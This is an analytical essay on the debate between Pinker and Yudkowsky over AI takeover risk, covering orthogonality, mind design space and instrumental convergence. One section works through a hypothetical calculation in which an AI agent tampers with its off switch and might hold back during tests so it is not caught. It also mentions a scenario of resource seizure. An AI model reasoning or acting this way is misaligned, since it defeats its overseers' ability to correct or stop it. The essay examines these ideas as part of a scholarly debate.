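# Yudkowsky's argument from the space of possible minds and Pinker's "alpha male" objection to AI risk

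## Pinker's claim that fear of AI projects male dominance onto intelligence

The dispute over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could take power from humans is partly about motives. The psychologist Steven Pinker holds that people who fear such a takeover have mistaken the urge to dominate, a trait of male primates, for a trait of intelligence in general. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that intelligence does not bring human urges with it, but still regards advanced AI as a grave danger.

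Pinker is a Harvard professor who studies language, visual cognition and social relations. He defends the computational theory of mind, which treats thinking as a kind of information processing, so he does not object in principle to the idea of a thinking machine. Yudkowsky has spent his career on AI and its risks. In 2002, as a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), he was already writing about the probable differences between humans and AIs (Yudkowsky 2002).

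The dates show that Yudkowsky and Pinker did not make their best-known statements in an exchange. Yudkowsky published *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, one of the posts arguing that human minds are a small part of the space of possible minds, in June 2008. Pinker's first known remark about "alpha-male psychology" came in November 2014, though he had published an early form of his argument in 1997.

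### Anthropomorphism, intelligence and goals

Anthropomorphism here means predicting a non-human thing by assuming that it thinks or feels as a human does. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of a driver who complains that the car didn't want to start. That complaint misleads nobody, but the habit is riskier with a machine that does plan and choose, because its behavior is complicated enough to make a human interpretation seem natural. In an August 2008 post, *When Anthropomorphism Became Stupid*, Yudkowsky argued that the mistake became obvious only once people understood that the brain's neurons carry out complex information processing and that evolution produced this complexity. On this view, pride and jealousy need machinery that there is no reason to expect in something evolution did not make.

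Pinker's accusation concerns the dominance drive, an evolved wish to outrank, subdue or control others for its own sake. His claim that people wrongly attach this drive to intelligence requires him to separate intelligence from goals. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A goal is the end that the planning serves. For example, the same route-finding software can guide an ambulance crew or a gang of bank robbers, and improving the software doesn't determine which of them it guides.

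Yudkowsky made the point more formally in a 2015 essay, excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. He distinguished an agent's beliefs, the probabilities it gives to states of the world, from its utility function, which ranks those states. The ranking contains information that the beliefs do not, a gap Yudkowsky traced to David Hume's 1739 observation about "is" and "ought". If a mind prefers a civilization of happy creatures to a universe full of paperclips, that preference enters its calculations somewhere. Reversing the preference at that point would produce another mind with the same beliefs and skill that prefers the paperclips.

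The general claim is that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a position on one axis doesn't determine the position on the other. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

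Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would see that some goals are not worth having. Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be superb at getting what he wants, and that ability is what matters for predicting what he will do. The thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. One cannot infer from it how probable each combination is, or which goals a particular way of building AI will tend to produce.

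### The argument step by step

Pinker words the argument a little differently each time he makes it. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
2. The goal comes from outside that ability. Being smart, in Pinker's phrase, "is not the same as wanting something".
3. Human beings have dominance drives as well as intelligence because natural selection, an inherently competitive process, shaped their brains.
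4. An AI comes from designers and has no such history, so nothing in its origin would give it the drive.
5. A takeover needs a motive. Unless somebody builds one in, the AI has none.

The first two steps of Pinker's argument amount to the orthogonality thesis in plain words. He uses the claim about natural selection to explain why so many people get this wrong. Every highly intelligent creature they have met belongs to one species, in which problem-solving comes with rivalry, so they assume the two must always go together.

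The computer scientist Daniel Hillis holds the view Pinker attacks. In another of the 2015 essays that MIRI excerpts, he predicted that thinking machines will be "ambitious, hungry for power", and "like us" in being so. In the same collection, the AI researcher Joscha Bach reached Pinker's conclusion, attributing the human desires for power and self-preservation to primate evolution and not to intelligence. Hillis also made an argument that bears on the contrast between evolved and designed things. He wrote that people designed governments and corporations to serve the common good, and these developed goals of their own anyway. This is weak evidence about AI, because governments and corporations are made up of people, who have human drives. But it does show that saying something was designed is different from saying it has only the goals its designers intended, and Pinker's last two steps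 need both claims.

Pinker also makes a psychological charge, but none of the argument's five steps depends on it. In a video interview for Big Think, he remarked that it may be no coincidence that the people who expect smart machines to dominate "all belong to a particular gender". If he were right, that would explain why certain men believe in a takeover, but it would not show that they are wrong.

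### From Asimov's robots to *Possible Minds*

The 1997 version starts from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which order a robot to avoid harming humans, to obey them, and to protect its own existence where the other two laws permit. Pinker, in *How the Mind Works*, praises Asimov for noticing that self-preservation does not arise by itself in a complex system and that somebody has to program it in. A robot that lets itself fall apart is just as easy to build, he writes, and many of the world's most intelligent machines at the time were cruise missiles and smart bombs, which destroy themselves on purpose. (Bostrom later argued that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep itself running, whether or not it values survival.)

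The ban on harming people puzzles Pinker more, because one could simply never order a robot to do harm. He concludes that Asimov, like everyone else, had mistaken a feature of human minds for a law of the universe, and that malevolence "does not come free with computation". He then asks why a desktop computer would want to seize power, mockingly suggesting more floppy disks or control of the railroads. Even a conspiracy of networked computers, he argues, would need one of them to volunteer to go first and would have to cope with draft-dodgers. He considers aggression a hard engineering problem.

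In his next sentence, Pinker said the same of "the kinder, gentler motives", which someone would also have to engineer. So in 1997 he argued that neither malice nor kindness comes with intelligence. In later versions of the argument, he kept the point about malice but said much less about kindness.

Pinker's "alpha male" objection comes from a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's ideas. He was one of 18 people who responded to Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), which complained that a quasi-religious mythology was distorting the technical field. At the time, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were publicly warning of AI, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had just come out. Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", and asked why superhumanly intelligent robots would want to depose their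 masters or massacre bystanders. He attributed despots and serial killers to a history of natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) quoted the comment within days to answer it, and *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), an article urging readers to take AI seriously, still quoted it a year and a half later.

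In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) reused most of the wording, but now used the claim about motives to argue that safety measures would hold. He had just argued that engineers would build in safeguards, as they do with table saws and space heaters, and he then raised the possibility that an AI would deliberately disable them. He replied, "Why would it want to?" and gave the alpha-male passage as the reason for thinking that it wouldn't.

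In the same essay, Pinker remarks that technological prophets do not consider that AI might develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilization. On Big Think, he cited women as proof that high intelligence can exist without megalomania. If a large group of highly intelligent beings mostly lacks the wish to dominate, intelligence alone cannot be enough to produce it. But the example is a much weaker basis for predicting how AI will behave, because women are also products of natural selection. Whatever restrains them from conquest is part of an evolved human psychology, which a machine has no more reason to share than a despot's. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, approvingly repeated both the alpha-male line and the female one in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017).

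Pinker gave the argument its fullest form in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which he adapted the Popular Science article *We're told to fear robots*. According to the reasoning he opposes, humans have used their intelligence to domesticate or exterminate animals, and technologically advanced societies have done much the same to less advanced ones, so a machine smarter than humans would do the same to us. Pinker compares this to worrying that jet planes, because they outfly eagles, will someday swoop down and seize our cattle. He also states that natural selection is competitive and that it bundled human reasoning with goals "such as dominating rivals and amassing resources".

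Pinker adds that a designed system "could just as easily" think like the shmoos, creatures in Al Capp's comic strip *Li'l Abner* that use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. The shmoo illustrates orthogonality well, since it is clever and wants nothing for itself. But "just as easily" is a stronger claim than orthogonality supports, because a shmoo-like mind could be possible and still be hard to build. On Pinker's own account in 1997, its generosity would be an engineering problem like any other.

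*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker's chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), omits the shmoos and the alpha male, who appears only in the introduction to the chapter. Pinker replaces them with theory. He treats reasoning as computation, which Alan Turing studied, and purpose as control, in the sense used by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. A control system compares the present state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference. The simplest example is a thermostat. The way it compares temperatures doesn't determine what temperature someone sets it to, and a cleverer thermostat would still need to be set. In these terms, people who expect intelligence to produce ambition confuse computation with control. This is the most careful statement of the distinction in any version of Pinker's argument, but it doesn't specify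 who or what sets a system's goals.

Pinker answered that question in *Steven Pinker*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, by saying that an AI's goals "will be whatever we set its goals as". On his view, a system won't maximize dominance if nobody designs it to. Orthogonality doesn't support this, because a goal that can vary independently of a system's intelligence may also differ from the one its designers intended.

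Pinker has continued to use this argument. In an exchange that readers discussed under the heading *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, he listed among his opponents' errors the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". In the fall of 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, accepted that AI has real dangers but suggested that "doomerism" may do more harm than good. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the topic dishonorable. In November Pinker published a long essay on the subject, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Days later he appeared on Shermer's podcast, in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), where one of the advertised questions was whether greater intelligence comes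 with a desire for power.

### What the argument refutes and what it assumes

Pinker is right that intelligence does not by itself produce a lust for power, which leaves little support for Hillis's forecast that machines will be hungry for power because they are "like us". MIRI agreed in its reply. It welcomed Pinker's acceptance of the orthogonality thesis and, like Pinker, dismissed the picture of AIs as megalomaniacal despots as anthropomorphism.

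Concluding from this that AI is safe assumes that only a wish to dominate could lead an AI to take over. People also seek power for other reasons. A mayor who cares only about finishing a bridge may still want control of the budget, and may be quite ruthless in pursuing it. MIRI worried that control would likewise be useful to an AI whatever it was trying to do. Pinker discusses machines that cause disaster while pursuing an innocent goal, but he treats that as a separate fear and responds with objections about testing and common sense. The alpha-male argument doesn't address it. This matters most for the question he raised in 2015 of why an AI would ever disable its safeguards, because a system with no interest in ruling anyone could still have a reason to disable them if they got in the way of its task.

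## Yudkowsky's argument that humans are a small part of the space of possible minds

Pinker explains why a machine would lack one human drive, while Yudkowsky's argument applies to every human trait, including the likeable ones. Yudkowsky made the argument in blog posts in the summer of 2008. The main ones are *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (June), about how different minds could be from one another, and *Humans in Funny Suits* (July), about why people have such trouble imagining this. The argument also appears in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which he had drafted by August 2006.

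### "AI" as a category

People often asked Yudkowsky what AIs would be like and what they would do. He calls this a trick question because it assumes that AIs have enough in common to generalize about them. Humans do, since they share a brain architecture, but "AI" covers any mind that somebody might build. Yudkowsky compares the term to "a word for everything that isn't a duck". He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

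He then describes a map of possible minds as a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, surrounded by an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which could be far smarter than humans but would still be people in a familiar sense. The "posthuman" minds that transhumans might grow into lie beyond the ellipse. The rest of the sphere holds minds-in-general, including AIs too strange to count even as posthuman. A still larger space of optimization processes surrounds the sphere. Yudkowsky uses this term for anything that reliably hits small targets among a vast number of possibilities. He puts natural selection outside the sphere because it produces eyes and wings without having a mind.

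The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar point in *The Universe of Minds* (2014). He estimated that about 7 billion human minds were alive and about 100 billion had ever existed, and called the differences among them trivial compared with the infinite range of possible designs. He added that the minds human engineers design occupy only a tiny region of that space, which matters when considering what sort of AI to expect.

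The petunia comparison relies on the biology that humans and petunias share. Both carry ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. Once many other genes depend on a gene, mutations in it tend to stop those genes from working, so evolution preserves it. AI designs need not inherit any such machinery from a common ancestor.

In a comment on the June post, Phil Goetz agreed that the space of minds is very large but called this argument invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block, and that one can build very different things from the same Lego bricks. By the same logic, he said, two works of literature from different countries might be less alike than *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu, because every English document contains the word "the". Another reader replied that Yudkowsky's point was about parts getting locked in, which happens in evolution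 and need not happen in AI design. Goetz is right that we can infer very little from a shared molecule about how similar two minds are. Still, Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that nothing forces AI designs to share their parts, though they may do so anyway because engineers copy what works.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky next quantifies this variety by considering only minds whose complete design fits into a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes). Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power of a trillion strings of that length, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. Most of these strings would not describe a mind, but even a tiny fraction of them can be an enormous number.

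Yudkowsky says that any claim that all minds do X has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, since a single exception would refute it. The claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true, so it is just as rash to say that no mind does X. He therefore advises against both kinds of generalization. "Every superintelligence will want power" is an example of the first kind, and "no truly intelligent being would want to hurt us" is an example of the second.

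The chances for a generalization to fail are not independent, however, so the count is less impressive than it looks. A commenter pointed out some months later that the counting argument works well for a property that depends on one particular bit, but badly for properties of the whole system. For example, Alan Turing proved that no procedure can work out, for every possible computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. So no mind on the list can do this, however many minds the list contains.

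Another reader answered that Yudkowsky had qualified his claims. He wrote that there is a possible mind with "almost any kind of logically consistent property", and a mind that solves Turing's problem isn't logically consistent. With this qualification, the argument is that anyone who says all minds share some trait has to explain why there can't be exceptions.

One later commenter tried to meet that demand for altruism and curiosity by arguing that members of an intelligent species deal with one another repeatedly, which tends to reward cooperation. This may well hold for social animals, but it gives much less reason to expect altruism in a machine that never had to get along with equals.

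### Why human minds are alike

Yudkowsky's reason for putting all humans in one small dot comes from genetics. He explained it in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, the post just before the one with the map. Suppose a complex adaptation needs six genes, and 10 percent of the population carries each of them, independently of the others. The chance that one individual has all six is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. So few individuals would benefit from the adaptation that natural selection would barely favor it.

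A complex adaptation therefore has to evolve gene by gene. The first gene must become nearly universal before a second gene that depends on it gains much of an advantage, and so on. By the time the adaptation is complex, every member of the species has some version of it. All birds have wings, for example, though some have smoother feathers than others. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, use the same reasoning to explain how people can share a human nature although each is genetically unique. Yudkowsky cites their work for this principle in his chapter.

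Yudkowsky makes one exception for the sexes, which can have different emotional makeups where selection has pushed them in opposite directions. This is compatible with Pinker's idea that the urge to dominate is especially male.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had overstated the rule. One observed that a gene can spread even if only 20 percent of the population carries the gene it depends on, as long as it doesn't harm the rest. Selection for it is then five times weaker, but may still be enough. The same reader noted that some variants do well only while rare, so they neither take over nor die out. These corrections are fair and make the human dot somewhat larger, but they don't bring AI any closer to it, because the rule concerns species that mix their genes in every generation.

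### Empathic inference

In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky uses the similarity between human brains to explain how people predict one another. A brain is far too complicated to work out neuron by neuron, so a person sets their own brain to imitate someone else's, including its beliefs and anger, and sees what they feel like doing. Yudkowsky calls this "empathic inference". It more or less works because both brains contain the same machinery. Other humans were also the only minds our ancestors had to model in any detail.

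The method fails when the other mind has different parts. An alien with no sense of humor could watch a Marx Brothers film and have no idea what was going on, or why anyone would choose to watch it. Yudkowsky expects some readers to argue that any intelligent species must evolve humor. He compares them to a tourist abroad who speaks English loudly and slowly, as if the listener must understand it deep down.

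His best-known example is the cover art of old science fiction magazines, on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists found the woman attractive and took this to be a fact about her that any creature would notice. They surely had no theory about the sexual evolution of giant insects. In the chapter, Yudkowsky imagines pointing out the mistake to an artist, who replies that the insect will soon realize that human skin is much nicer and softer than a shell. This reply repeats the mistake, because only something with roughly human tastes would prefer soft skin to a shell.

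Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment there, in which the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil tested people who firmly believed that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once. Yet when these people retold stories about God or answered questions about them, they described a being that was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group got the same stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the earth. They humanized Uncomp too, though less than the first group did God. The study shows that people can sincerely deny that a machine is like a human and still imagine it as human. But it was about attention and location, so it offers no direct evidence that people also attribute human motives to machines.

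In the July post, Yudkowsky uses natural selection as a real example of an alien optimizer. It builds complex machines without feeling anything, though he expects some readers to insist that anything able to build them must have something like emotions. Many biologists before the 1960s still reasoned about natural selection by asking, in effect, what they would do in its place, and they predicted all sorts of pleasant results that did not occur.

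One early comment on the July post complained that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is very weak advice, since it can only make people less certain. That is true of the argument so far, which gives people reason to distrust one method of prediction but doesn't supply another.

### From anger and humor to dominance and kindness

The two main posts use anger, humor and sexual attraction as examples and don't directly discuss dominance or benevolence. The conclusion that an AI will by default have neither a lust for power nor a concern for people is an application of their argument. Yudkowsky comes closest to stating it himself in the chapter, where he objects both to storytellers who announce that AIs will attack with "marching robot armies" and to those who announce that AIs will cure cancer. He urges readers not to invent reasons why an optimization process in general would be friendly,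 and gives the example of natural selection, which "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you", but won't leave you alone either.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky also names the mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, calling it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. In his example, someone concludes that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. The argument gives no reason to think that the superintelligence would want to. Yudkowsky finds the same mistake in the argument that we should not build a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity, and in the argument that we should build one because it could save millions of lives. Pinker criticizes the first argument in the same way when he says that a takeover needs a motive. Yudkowsky had published both criticisms years before Pinker's alpha-male remark.

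### From possible minds to expected minds

None of this establishes how likely an AI is to have a given trait. Suppose a trait, such as kindness or a drive to dominate, requires 100 particular bits in a mind's design to be set correctly. If someone set every bit by flipping a coin, the probability of getting the trait would be 2^-100, or about 8 in 10^31.

Now suppose that a training process starts from the same random design, changes one of the 100 bits at a time, and keeps each change that brings the design closer to having the trait. About 50 bits will be right at the start, and after the process has tried each bit once, all 100 will always be right. The space of designs is as large as before, but the probability of getting the trait has gone from almost zero to one. A count of possible minds therefore can't give a probability unless we also specify how the minds are made.

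Yudkowsky's chapter points out that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange a Toyota Corolla's atoms would make a working car. He uses the example to show how much optimization it takes to hit a small target. But Toyota produces Corollas reliably, so the example shows equally well that people can routinely hit a tiny target once they know how.

Training may detect only some of what matters. Suppose it can check 90 of the 100 bits, because the other ten affect behavior only in situations that never arise during training. If nothing pushes those ten in either direction, the chance that all of them are right is 2^-10, or 1 in 1,024. Real traits don't divide neatly into bits, and a real training process might well favor the right or wrong settings for the part it can't check. But much of the argument between Yudkowsky and his critics is about how much training leaves unchecked,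 and what determines how the unchecked part turns out.

### How people actually make AIs

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" and was once head of research at Yudkowsky's institute, makes the sampling objection in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He recalls hearing that a mind chosen at random from mindspace would almost certainly not care about humans. He thinks this is probably true but irrelevant, because choosing a mind at random would be bizarre and difficult. He writes that real AIs will come from a "very biased distribution", because people will start them off with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans.

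This defeats any argument that treats the next AI as a random draw, but Yudkowsky doesn't make that argument in his 2008 chapter. He says the task is to choose one particular design whose good effects people have sound reasons to expect, not to predict what an arbitrary AI design would do. He compares this to civil engineering, where nobody can say whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton truck, but engineers can design one bridge that will.

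Yudkowsky worries that AI researchers will work more like alchemists, piling up algorithms that happen to work without understanding the result, and will believe that it is friendly anyway. When Goertzel says that people will start AIs off with human values, he assumes that they know how to do it, which is what Yudkowsky doubts. Goertzel does offer some evidence, since training already influences how language models behave. He also argues that intelligence and compassion tend to go together, because mammals are both smarter and more compassionate than reptiles. That comparison is weaker evidence, because mammals share an evolutionary history of caring for their young, which a machine doesn't have.

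A reader of the July post had raised a related question in 2008, asking how alien a mind would really be if it "grew up" in our culture and had to function well around us. Other commenters brought up apes raised by humans. Nim Chimpsky went to live with a human family at two weeks old, and Washoe grew up in conditions as close as possible to a human child's. According to one commenter, both chimpanzees learned hundreds of signs but little or no grammar, and became hard to control as they matured. Another disputed that they became hard to control, saying that Nim had gone to a laboratory young and that people who met Washoe found her charming. On either account, a human upbringing did not produce a human mind, because the chimpanzee's brain limited what it could learn from that upbringing. The cases are weaker evidence about language models, which learn grammar very well.

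Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, gave a more technical version of the objection in 2023, after Yudkowsky had repeated the image of a giant sphere with humans in one tiny corner. Pope called the image extremely misleading because data with many dimensions rarely fills its space evenly and usually clusters in thin strands. For example, a thread may hang in a three-dimensional room, but a single number, the distance along the thread, specifies any point on it. Pope cited a training technique that works in a space of about 30 million dimensions but, by his account, yields a set of possible "minds" with 40 dimensions or fewer. He acknowledged that ordinary training restricts the outcome much less, but he still expected the result to be tiny compared with the whole space.

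Pope thinks the learning process and the data largely determine what a trained AI will be like. In his view, few learning processes work well, and the successful ones resemble the brain's in combining a lot of prediction with a little learning from reward. The data is mostly human writing. He therefore expects AIs to occupy a small region of the map and to be more like humans than it suggests.

Pope gives good reasons to expect that AIs trained in similar ways will resemble one another, which makes Yudkowsky's remark about the petunia a weaker guide to the systems companies now build. This doesn't show that those AIs will also resemble humans, since they could occupy a small region of the space of possible minds that is some distance from the human dot. Training on human writing does make a model more like us, because predicting that writing well requires learning a lot about how people think.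 But a system might learn to predict what an angry person will write without having anything that works like anger. We need evidence about trained models to determine how closely they resemble humans.

### Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism

Yudkowsky and Soares, who also works at MIRI, restated the argument in 2025 in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to their book. They add a second error to the one Yudkowsky had described in 2008. "Mechanomorphism" is their word for assuming that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine, rigid and incapable of creativity. They say they reject both errors even when the argument is "for our side". For example, the claim that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at having worked without pay would support their conclusion, but they reject it because nothing shows that an AI would have the machinery behind human resentment.

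Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of mechanomorphism is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who declared in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him. In a 1996 match, IBM's Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn in what Kasparov called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He won that match but lost the next one in 1997. By searching an immense number of positions and scoring them fairly crudely, Deep Blue found moves that a human would have needed inspiration to find. It had no passion for chess and no intuition about loose pawns. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Kasparov was indirectly anthropomorphizing machines when he assumed that a player without passion or intuition would play like a human who lacked them.

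The same example bears on Pope's argument, because it shows a machine matching human output by quite different means.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that predicting an AI requires looking at how people made it and how it behaves. They forecast that a superintelligence would more likely be indifferent to humans than hateful, and might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. They base this forecast on an account of how training shapes an AI's goals, and on what an AI with almost any goal would have reason to do. The size of mind design space can't support the forecast by itself.

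## Can an AI without human drives still be dangerous?

An AI without human drives would have no lust for power, but it would also lack whatever keeps most people from harming one another. Bostrom writes that even an alien from a social species might be loyal to its group or worry about its reputation, because it too would have evolved, whereas an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things".

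Pinker's argument can be used against him, because if it is a mistake to expect a despot's ambition in a machine, it is also a mistake to expect a decent person's scruples. Pinker can hardly object to this, since he wrote in 1997 that someone would have to engineer kind motives too. A person who sends a human assistant out for coffee doesn't have to add that the assistant mustn't push anybody under a bus, because the assistant already knows that and cares about the other people on the street.

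It is debatable whether Pinker makes this mistake himself when he brings up the shmoos and an AI that develops "along female lines". He may only be illustrating what is possible, since a single counterexample, even an imaginary one, is enough to refute the view that intelligence must bring a will to dominate. But if he means these examples as a forecast, they are projections too, because an AI without human drives would have neither a shmoo's wish to please nor a woman's conscience. The charitable reading fits the passages about what intelligence is, but not the 2015 essay, where Pinker predicted that an AI would leave its safeguards alone.

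### Why an AI might resist being switched off

A machine isn't dangerous just because it lacks kindness, since a pocket calculator lacks it too and is harmless. Pinker's critics still have to explain why an AI would do anything harmful.

Bostrom describes three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives. And even if we know nothing about its final goal, we can ask what would be useful for almost any goal. Pinker relies on designers being able to set the goal. Goertzel and Pope rely on something like inheritance, through human upbringing and human writing. Yudkowsky needs the third method because his argument about the space of possible minds leaves the AI's goal unknown.

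The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro developed that argument in 2008. He wrote of "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out tax returns, yet people with all sorts of goals do it because trouble over taxes would get in their way. He uses the term instrumental convergence to mean that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These include staying in operation, acquiring money and computing power, and keeping one's present goals, since an agent whose goals are changed will stop working toward the old ones.

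An AI agent can have a reason to tamper with its off switch even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy power. Suppose an agent will succeed at its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it tampers with the switch, that chance falls to 0.01. Its probability of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 if it tampers. An agent that chooses whatever makes success most likely will tamper, whether its task is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

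Now suppose that success is worth 1 to the agent, but that its training has also made it treat tampering as bad in itself. The agent will leave the switch alone if it counts tampering as a loss of more than 0.891 − 0.72 = 0.171, which is a fairly modest aversion. The loss needed grows with the value of the task, so if success is worth 10, it has to exceed 1.71. If the agent only dislikes getting caught, and expects to get caught half the time, the penalty for getting caught has to be twice as large.

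The choice also changes if the agent cares about what its operators want. Suppose they switch it off only when they see that finishing the task would do harm, and that the agent counts a harmful result as −1. Leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.72. Tampering lets harmful cases go ahead 19 percent of the time, so it is worth only 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.19) = 0.549. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone without any special rule about switches.

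The argument has other limits. An agent whose task takes one second gains almost nothing by tampering, because people are unlikely to switch it off in that time. Bostrom notes that software able to copy itself may not need a particular copy to survive, and that an agent may have reason to change its own goals, for example so that others will trust it to keep a bargain.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that an AI told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the world's resources to build more computers. According to Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), AI has now helped prove the hypothesis, whereas in 2024 it was limited to chatbots. If so, the proof didn't require a takeover. That wouldn't refute Minsky, because an AI that can finish a job with the computers it has gains little by seizing more. But it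 would show that a very hard goal isn't enough to make a takeover worthwhile.

Instrumental convergence can't establish what training will make an AI care about. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk written with help from Yudkowsky and Soares, claims separately that a superintelligence is very likely to behave in a goal-oriented way and that it is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. Instrumental convergence supports neither claim, but it shows why an AI that fit both would be dangerous.

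### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Pinker's examples of an innocent goal gone wrong include an AI that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam, and one that puts everybody on dopamine drips to make them happy. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand what its instructions meant. In his view, balancing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are part of intelligence itself.

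In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with much of this. They say that people who imagine an AI wiping out humanity without realizing that its operators wanted something else are treating it like a runaway lawn mower. In their view, a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators meant, but they worry that it "won't care what we want".

Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and goals supports his critics here. Knowing what someone wants is a belief, and it doesn't entail the goal of giving it to them. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims' wishes very well. Pinker would do better to argue that training an AI to interpret instructions also trains it to follow them. That may be true, but it is a claim about the results of training and doesn't follow from the meaning of "intelligence".

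The point about balancing goals has a similar gap, because a system can balance only the goals it has. Scheduling software for a trucking firm might balance fuel, wages and punctuality very well and still send trucks past homes at night, because the residents' sleep isn't one of its goals.

Pinker took the point further in 2019 when he replied to Émile P. Torres, who studies existential risk and then wrote as Phil Torres. Torres had objected that Pinker listed the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the experts who dismiss the threat, although Russell worries about poorly designed AI. In a letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Pinker wrote that no one would ever build a machine whose single goal was to make paperclips, and that an AI with a single goal "is not in the least bit I", meaning intelligent.

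But Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, which requires only one goal. The danger also doesn't depend on the agent having a single goal. In the calculation above, "success" could be a weighted score on twenty goals, and the agent would still tamper with the switch unless one of those goals gave it a reason to leave it alone.

### Engineers and safeguards

Pinker wrote in his letter about Torres that "even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." He has good evidence that advanced societies make technology safer. In the 2019 chapter, he reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transportation accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the last century. By his own account, though, governments and engineers achieved this by learning from accidents, using "feedback from accident statistics".

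That method works if people can survive the accidents and if the product behaves the same way during an inspection as it does afterward. A food processor meets the second condition because it can't tell when it is being inspected. An AI agent might be able to recognize a test, and if it expected to get caught tampering during one, it would have a reason to wait until the test was over.

Pinker also argues that without human cooperation an AI with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". But people have an obvious reason to cooperate, since an AI agent can do more for them if they give it access to their files, money and machines. He also advises simply not building a malevolent computer with unlimited powers.

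Competition makes this kind of restraint harder. Buterin opposes a plan, which he attributes to Alexander, in which the more responsible AI companies would build dangerous systems as fast as they can, use their lead to make them safer, and release them just before less careful rivals caught up. A company following this plan could still test its systems thoroughly, but its competitors' progress would set the deadline.

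In a 2023 email discussion published by the commentator Richard Hanania, Pinker said that only a "hypothetical clueless engineer" would find it natural to build an AI with the goal of maximizing its power. He is probably right about engineers, but the agent that tampers with its switch doesn't have that goal. Pinker attributes the human urge to amass resources to natural selection, which presumably favored it because resources are useful. They would be just as useful to a machine without that urge.

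### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

Pinker's more fundamental objection is that intelligence is "a contraption of gadgets", each with its own knowledge of how to do something, rather than a single quantity that an AI could have more of. An AI may be very good at some things, but he sees no reason to expect one that can solve every problem.

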